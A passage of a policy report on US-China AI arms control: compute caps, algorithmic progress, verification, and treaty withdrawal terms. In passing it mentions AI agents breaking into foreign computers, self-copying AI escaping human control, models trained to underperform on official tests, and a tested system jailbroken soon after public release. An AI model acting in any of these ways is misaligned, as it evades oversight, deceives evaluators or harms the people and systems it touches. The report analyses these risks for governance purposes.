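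An agreement could also set the limit by test results. Baker's example is a rule that would stop a training run if the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reached an agreed level. Such a rule would be closer to what governments fear than a limit on the number of operations, and it would not restrict harmless models. But the tests would have to take place during the run, and each government would have to trust the other to choose suitable tests and report the results honestly. Inspectors inside the data center could help with that, but they would need the access that Daley expects governments to resist giving.

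Limits on use seem easier to negotiate, while limits on training seem easier to verify, at least for very large runs. The two kinds of limit also address different dangers. A government worried about a faulty targeting system has little reason to ban large training runs, and one worried about losing control of a new model would gain little from a treaty on drones.

### What governments had agreed by November 2026

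The United States and China have not agreed to limit research or training, but according to Scher and colleagues, they agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. That agreement limits use, and CNAS thinks an adversary probably could not tell whether a country was following a limit of that kind.

In September 2026, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected a meeting by November. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan and said the two countries would also set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, noted that in its announcement the White House did not say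 which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the governments would share.

By November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue was established and that the United States and China were still setting up the channel. He said he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The talks would then cover testing, but sharing methods does not oblige anyone to stop a model that fails.

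Like the Standing Consultative Commission, the channel gives rivals a place to raise an alarming event privately. The Commission could compare an event with the terms of a treaty, whereas American and Chinese officials have no agreed limits on training.

The specialists VOA interviewed expected the talks to produce a system for reporting incidents and nothing close to general rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely reason to use the channel would be that an AI agent had broken into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. McGuire thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that the two countries' relations could support.

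## Keeping an AI agreement current, and leaving it

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, they would face the two problems that weakened the ABM Treaty. Engineers would develop things the negotiators had not foreseen, and one country might eventually want to leave. The first problem would probably come sooner than it did with missile defense. Thirteen years passed between the signing of the ABM Treaty and the open quarrel over lasers in space, but a limit on computation starts to lose its effect in its first year.

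### Why a fixed cap gets looser

Researchers keep finding better methods and data that let them train equally capable models with less computation, which they usually call algorithmic progress. Under a fixed cap on computation, developers can therefore train more capable models each year. Nitze worried about something similar in 1972, when he warned a Soviet negotiator that new technology could make a limit of 100 interceptors meaningless.

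If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a training run of C operations achieves as much after t years as this larger run would have achieved with the original methods:

equivalent run = C × gᵗ

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run at that cap after three years would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger would today. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would match a run 216 times larger.

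Estimates of the real gain differ a lot. Scher and colleagues relied on a figure of threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about threefold, but from the cost of running models. The researchers found that the price of getting a given test score from the best models fell by a factor of five to ten each year, then removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Their estimate is therefore better evidence about the cost of running a model than about the cost of training one.

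*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists this estimate beside two others. The research group Epoch AI calculated that the computation needed halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about four times a year. A later Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts the gain at several times a year and possibly ten or more.

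The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft agreement. For each level of ability, MIRI's analyst found the models that had reached it with the least computation so far and fitted a line through them. He then combined the levels using weights he chose by judgment. The lowest figure, 1.6, comes from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. Gundlach held the training data and model size fixed in that paper, so his figure leaves out the benefit of better data.

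Under the draft, a run below 10²² operations needs no permission. The last column below shows how long it would take such a run to match what a run at the cap can do today.

| Yearly gain | Source | Value of a run at the cap after three years | Time until a 10²² run matches today's 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 4 times | 9.8 years |
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | 27 times | 4.2 years |
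| 6 times | Example above | 216 times | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, as a possibility | 1,000 times | 2 years |
| 60 times | MIRI | 216,000 times | 1.1 years |

The higher figures may overstate what would happen under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, points out that some improvements save little computation in a small training run and a lot in a large one. Developers' runs grew about fourfold a year, so old improvements kept saving more, which looked like a stream of new discoveries. Two such improvements, the transformer (the design behind today's chatbots) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, account for 88 percent of the gain the researchers estimated for 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. As Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains, the apparent gains would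 have been much smaller if runs had not kept growing.

A cap would stop that growth, so 27 times may be too high. But the 88 percent rests on extrapolation and covers only the initial training of language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with about the same amount of computation, which is close to what a cap would allow, and finds that the later ones were still more capable.

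### Lowering the cap

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a co-author of the draft, accepts that governments would have to do this once developers could train dangerous models below the cap. He does not propose a timetable, but negotiators could write one into the agreement, for example by dividing the cap by three each year.

With a timetable, companies would know the rules in advance and no government could block a reduction. But the negotiators would have to guess the rate. If the real gain were tenfold a year, a run at the falling cap would still be worth 37 times as much after three years. If it were only 1.6-fold, the cap would by then be almost seven times stricter than necessary.

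A lower cap also requires a wider search for chips. The largest group of chips the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the cap fell to 3.7 × 10²² after three years, the same chips could reach it in 27 days. To keep the two-year margin, inspectors would have to monitor any group of chips with more than 0.6 of an H100's computing power, so even one H100 would need monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if methods keep improving, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

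Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the limit comes down, the search for chips already hidden would fail first, because satellites may miss the smaller sites. Inspectors could still control the chips at declared sites, because they could cut the power as a last resort, and governments could still track new chips.

Public records have similar limits. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. It looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten left consumer chips out of their analysis, and a cap that kept falling would eventually cover them.

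### Letting a technical body decide

Governments could also let specialists set the rate. Under the draft, the technical body may test models that developers have trained legally, which would show how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of computation. If waiting would be a security risk, its director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless approved by the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, a majority of a 15-member council could keep the change in force even if both countries objected.

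The veto would have a different effect under the AI draft than it had under the ABM Treaty. Agreed Statement D left limits on new kinds of missile defense to later agreement, and both governments accepted that neither could deploy such a defense in the meantime, so disagreement kept the new technology out of use. Under the AI draft, disagreement brings back the old cap, which better methods have already made less restrictive. This contrast is an inference from the two texts.

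Scher and colleagues regard the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the agreement, but it makes tightening a cap that has become too loose just as hard. The draft also calls for a review conference every three years. With a threefold yearly gain, the cap would become 27 times looser between conferences. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter.

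A timetable could partly solve this problem by lowering the cap at an agreed rate unless both governments voted to hold it. Neither government could then loosen the cap with a veto. The technical body could recommend faster or slower cuts as it learned more, though a faster cut would still need both governments' approval.

### Limiting research or banning an ability

Limits on research would address the cause of the problem, and Barnett thinks governments would need some to restrain AI for more than a few months. But inspectors would then have to watch people and ideas as well as machines.

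The United States has tried something similar with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making them is secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine The Progressive from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violated freedom of speech. A comparable rule for AI would affect a large and fairly open field. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend its top conferences. The rule would become much less effective if AI systems learned to do the research themselves, because interviews with human researchers would then reveal less of the work.

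Negotiators could instead ban a dangerous ability, however a developer produced it. On the narrow reading, the ABM Treaty did this for missile defenses by restricting new devices that could substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich suggests, for example, banning AI that can copy itself without human help or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. Such a ban would not need updating whenever training became cheaper.

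But someone has to measure the ability. Finke acknowledges that nobody has a specification that would hold up against a developer trying to get around it. A company might, for example, train a model to do badly on the official test. Barnett adds that existing tests often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to say where the forbidden level begins.

The draft also has a definition of this type, which describes superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, inspectors would again count training operations.

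| Remedy | Cost in certainty | Cost in intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cap that falls on a timetable | The chosen rate may be wrong in either direction | Inspectors must find ever smaller groups of chips |
| Technical body that revises the cap | Companies cannot plan far ahead, and a veto can restore the old cap | Officials test private models, and each cut widens the search for chips |
| Limits on research | Much depends on how officials interpret the boundaries | Governments monitor researchers and what they publish |
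| Ban on an ability | Tests may miss the ability, or find it only after training | Officials need access to models during and after training |

### Deciding what the words mean

The ABM Treaty's negotiators left "develop" and "deploy" undefined, and their successors argued about both. The AI draft has 20 definitions, some of them carefully written. Its definition of a training run includes later adjustments to a finished model. Operations count in full at any level of precision, so a developer can't get a run under the cap by using less precise arithmetic.

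Even so, new technology could fall outside these definitions. A model can often do better if it spends more computation on each problem, or if users find better ways to prompt it. Neither changes the model's parameters, so neither counts as training. The draft also leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues does not provide for a shared record of the negotiations. The lack of such a record made the ABM dispute much worse. Scher and colleagues publish notes explaining the purpose of each article. Governments could likewise sign an agreed commentary with examples of permitted and forbidden training runs. The commentary would become outdated as methods changed, but a later official would find it harder to claim that the other side had never accepted a limit.

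Unlike the ABM Treaty, the draft also sets deadlines for answering complaints. A country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, the Executive Council can ask the technical body for evidence, hold closed sessions and rule on whether a violation occurred. It can then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

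The Standing Consultative Commission could not rule against either superpower. This council would work more like a court for other countries, but in practice it could not rule against the United States or China, because its decisions need consensus and either country would have to vote for a finding against itself.

An unresolved argument over wording would also be more dangerous than it was in the 1980s. The draft lets a country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement act alone as a last resort. The country can sabotage computers or bomb a data center, and the council reviews the action afterward. Banned research is among the violations that could justify this, so a disagreement over which research "materially" advances toward superintelligence could end in an attack.

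### Deciding when the limits can end

Finke examined the end provisions of earlier treaties, including the ABM Treaty and others on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None specified conditions for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave before then. Some treaties had a fixed term, such as START's 15 years, but reaching an expiry date does not show that the danger has passed.

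The gap would matter more for AI, because many people who want to limit training also want to resume it once they know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues mention possible conditions, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend). They leave the details open, and their agreement would continue indefinitely in the meantime.

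Finke recommends that the agreement first run for five years. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the governments could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. He takes the idea partly from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. With AI, the limits would apply from the start, and only the conditions for relaxing them would be settled later.

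Waiting makes sense because good conditions are hard to write. An agreement could, for example, relax its limits once a system reliably refuses harmful requests. Finke describes a system that researchers tested for 3,000 hours, in which time no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. After the researchers opened it to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that had relied on the first result would have relaxed the limits too early.

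Finke thinks it matters more that a condition reflects the real danger than that everyone can verify it. The ABM Treaty gives some reason to doubt this priority. A condition such as "adequate preparedness" could lead to the same kind of argument as the treaty's term "component" did, with each government judging the evidence by whether it wanted to resume.

The five-year term has other weaknesses. Finke admits that companies expecting the agreement to lapse can spend the time preparing for larger runs, and everyone who wants it to end knows when to lobby. If methods improved threefold each year despite the agreement, developers would be 243 times as efficient at the end of the term as at the start, and could use all of that gain in their first large run. The term also favors whoever wants to end the agreement, because extending it takes consent and letting it lapse does not. An indefinite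 agreement has the opposite bias, since either the United States or China could keep the limits in place long after the danger had passed, and the other could only respond by withdrawing.

### Leaving early

The American withdrawal of 2002 followed the ABM Treaty's Article XV, which required six months' notice. Both AI proposals borrow its test of "extraordinary events", but they differ on what happens next:

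| | ABM Treaty | Finke's recommendation | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, then agreed conditions, a two-year extension or an end | Unlimited |
| Notice | Six months | Four months | 12 months |
| Equipment | The country keeps it | No requirement to give it up | The country gives up or disables its large chip clusters and its equipment for making AI chips |

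Finke bases his four-month notice period on how fast a country can build a data center. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has been far behind but obtains enough chips to reach the cap and starts building. The fastest large data center so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt data center would take 12. With four months' notice, members could be free of the limits by the time the newcomer finished. He reports that this notice period would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

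This calculation helps a member that wants to respond quickly to an outsider much more than it helps the members left behind when a major power withdraws. The withdrawing power might already have enough chips to reach the draft's cap within hours, so the others would have little warning beyond the notice itself. The building time also depends on the cap. Finke assumes a cap high enough to need a large data center, but 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and a site for them would take less time to set up.

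If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, an odd example because that treaty allowed countries to leave and Japan did. Even without a withdrawal clause, a country can sometimes leave a treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a new rival could qualify.

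Scher and colleagues try to make sure that a country gains nothing by leaving. During the 12 months, it would have to help inspectors confirm that it could no longer train or use dangerous AI, and it would have to hand over or permanently disable the equipment. After that, other countries could still use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

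A small country might destroy its chips before leaving an AI agreement, but a government that thinks its supreme interests require better AI has little reason to do so. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build a missile defense. If Washington or Beijing left and kept its chips, the other parties would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

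They suggest stronger measures that the draft does not include. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters, or new chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either would make the promise to give up the chips easier to enforce. But security mechanisms that could withstand a determined government may take two to five years to develop. And a switch meant for use against a country that leaves the agreement could also be useful in a war, so neither military is likely to want one in computers it depends on.
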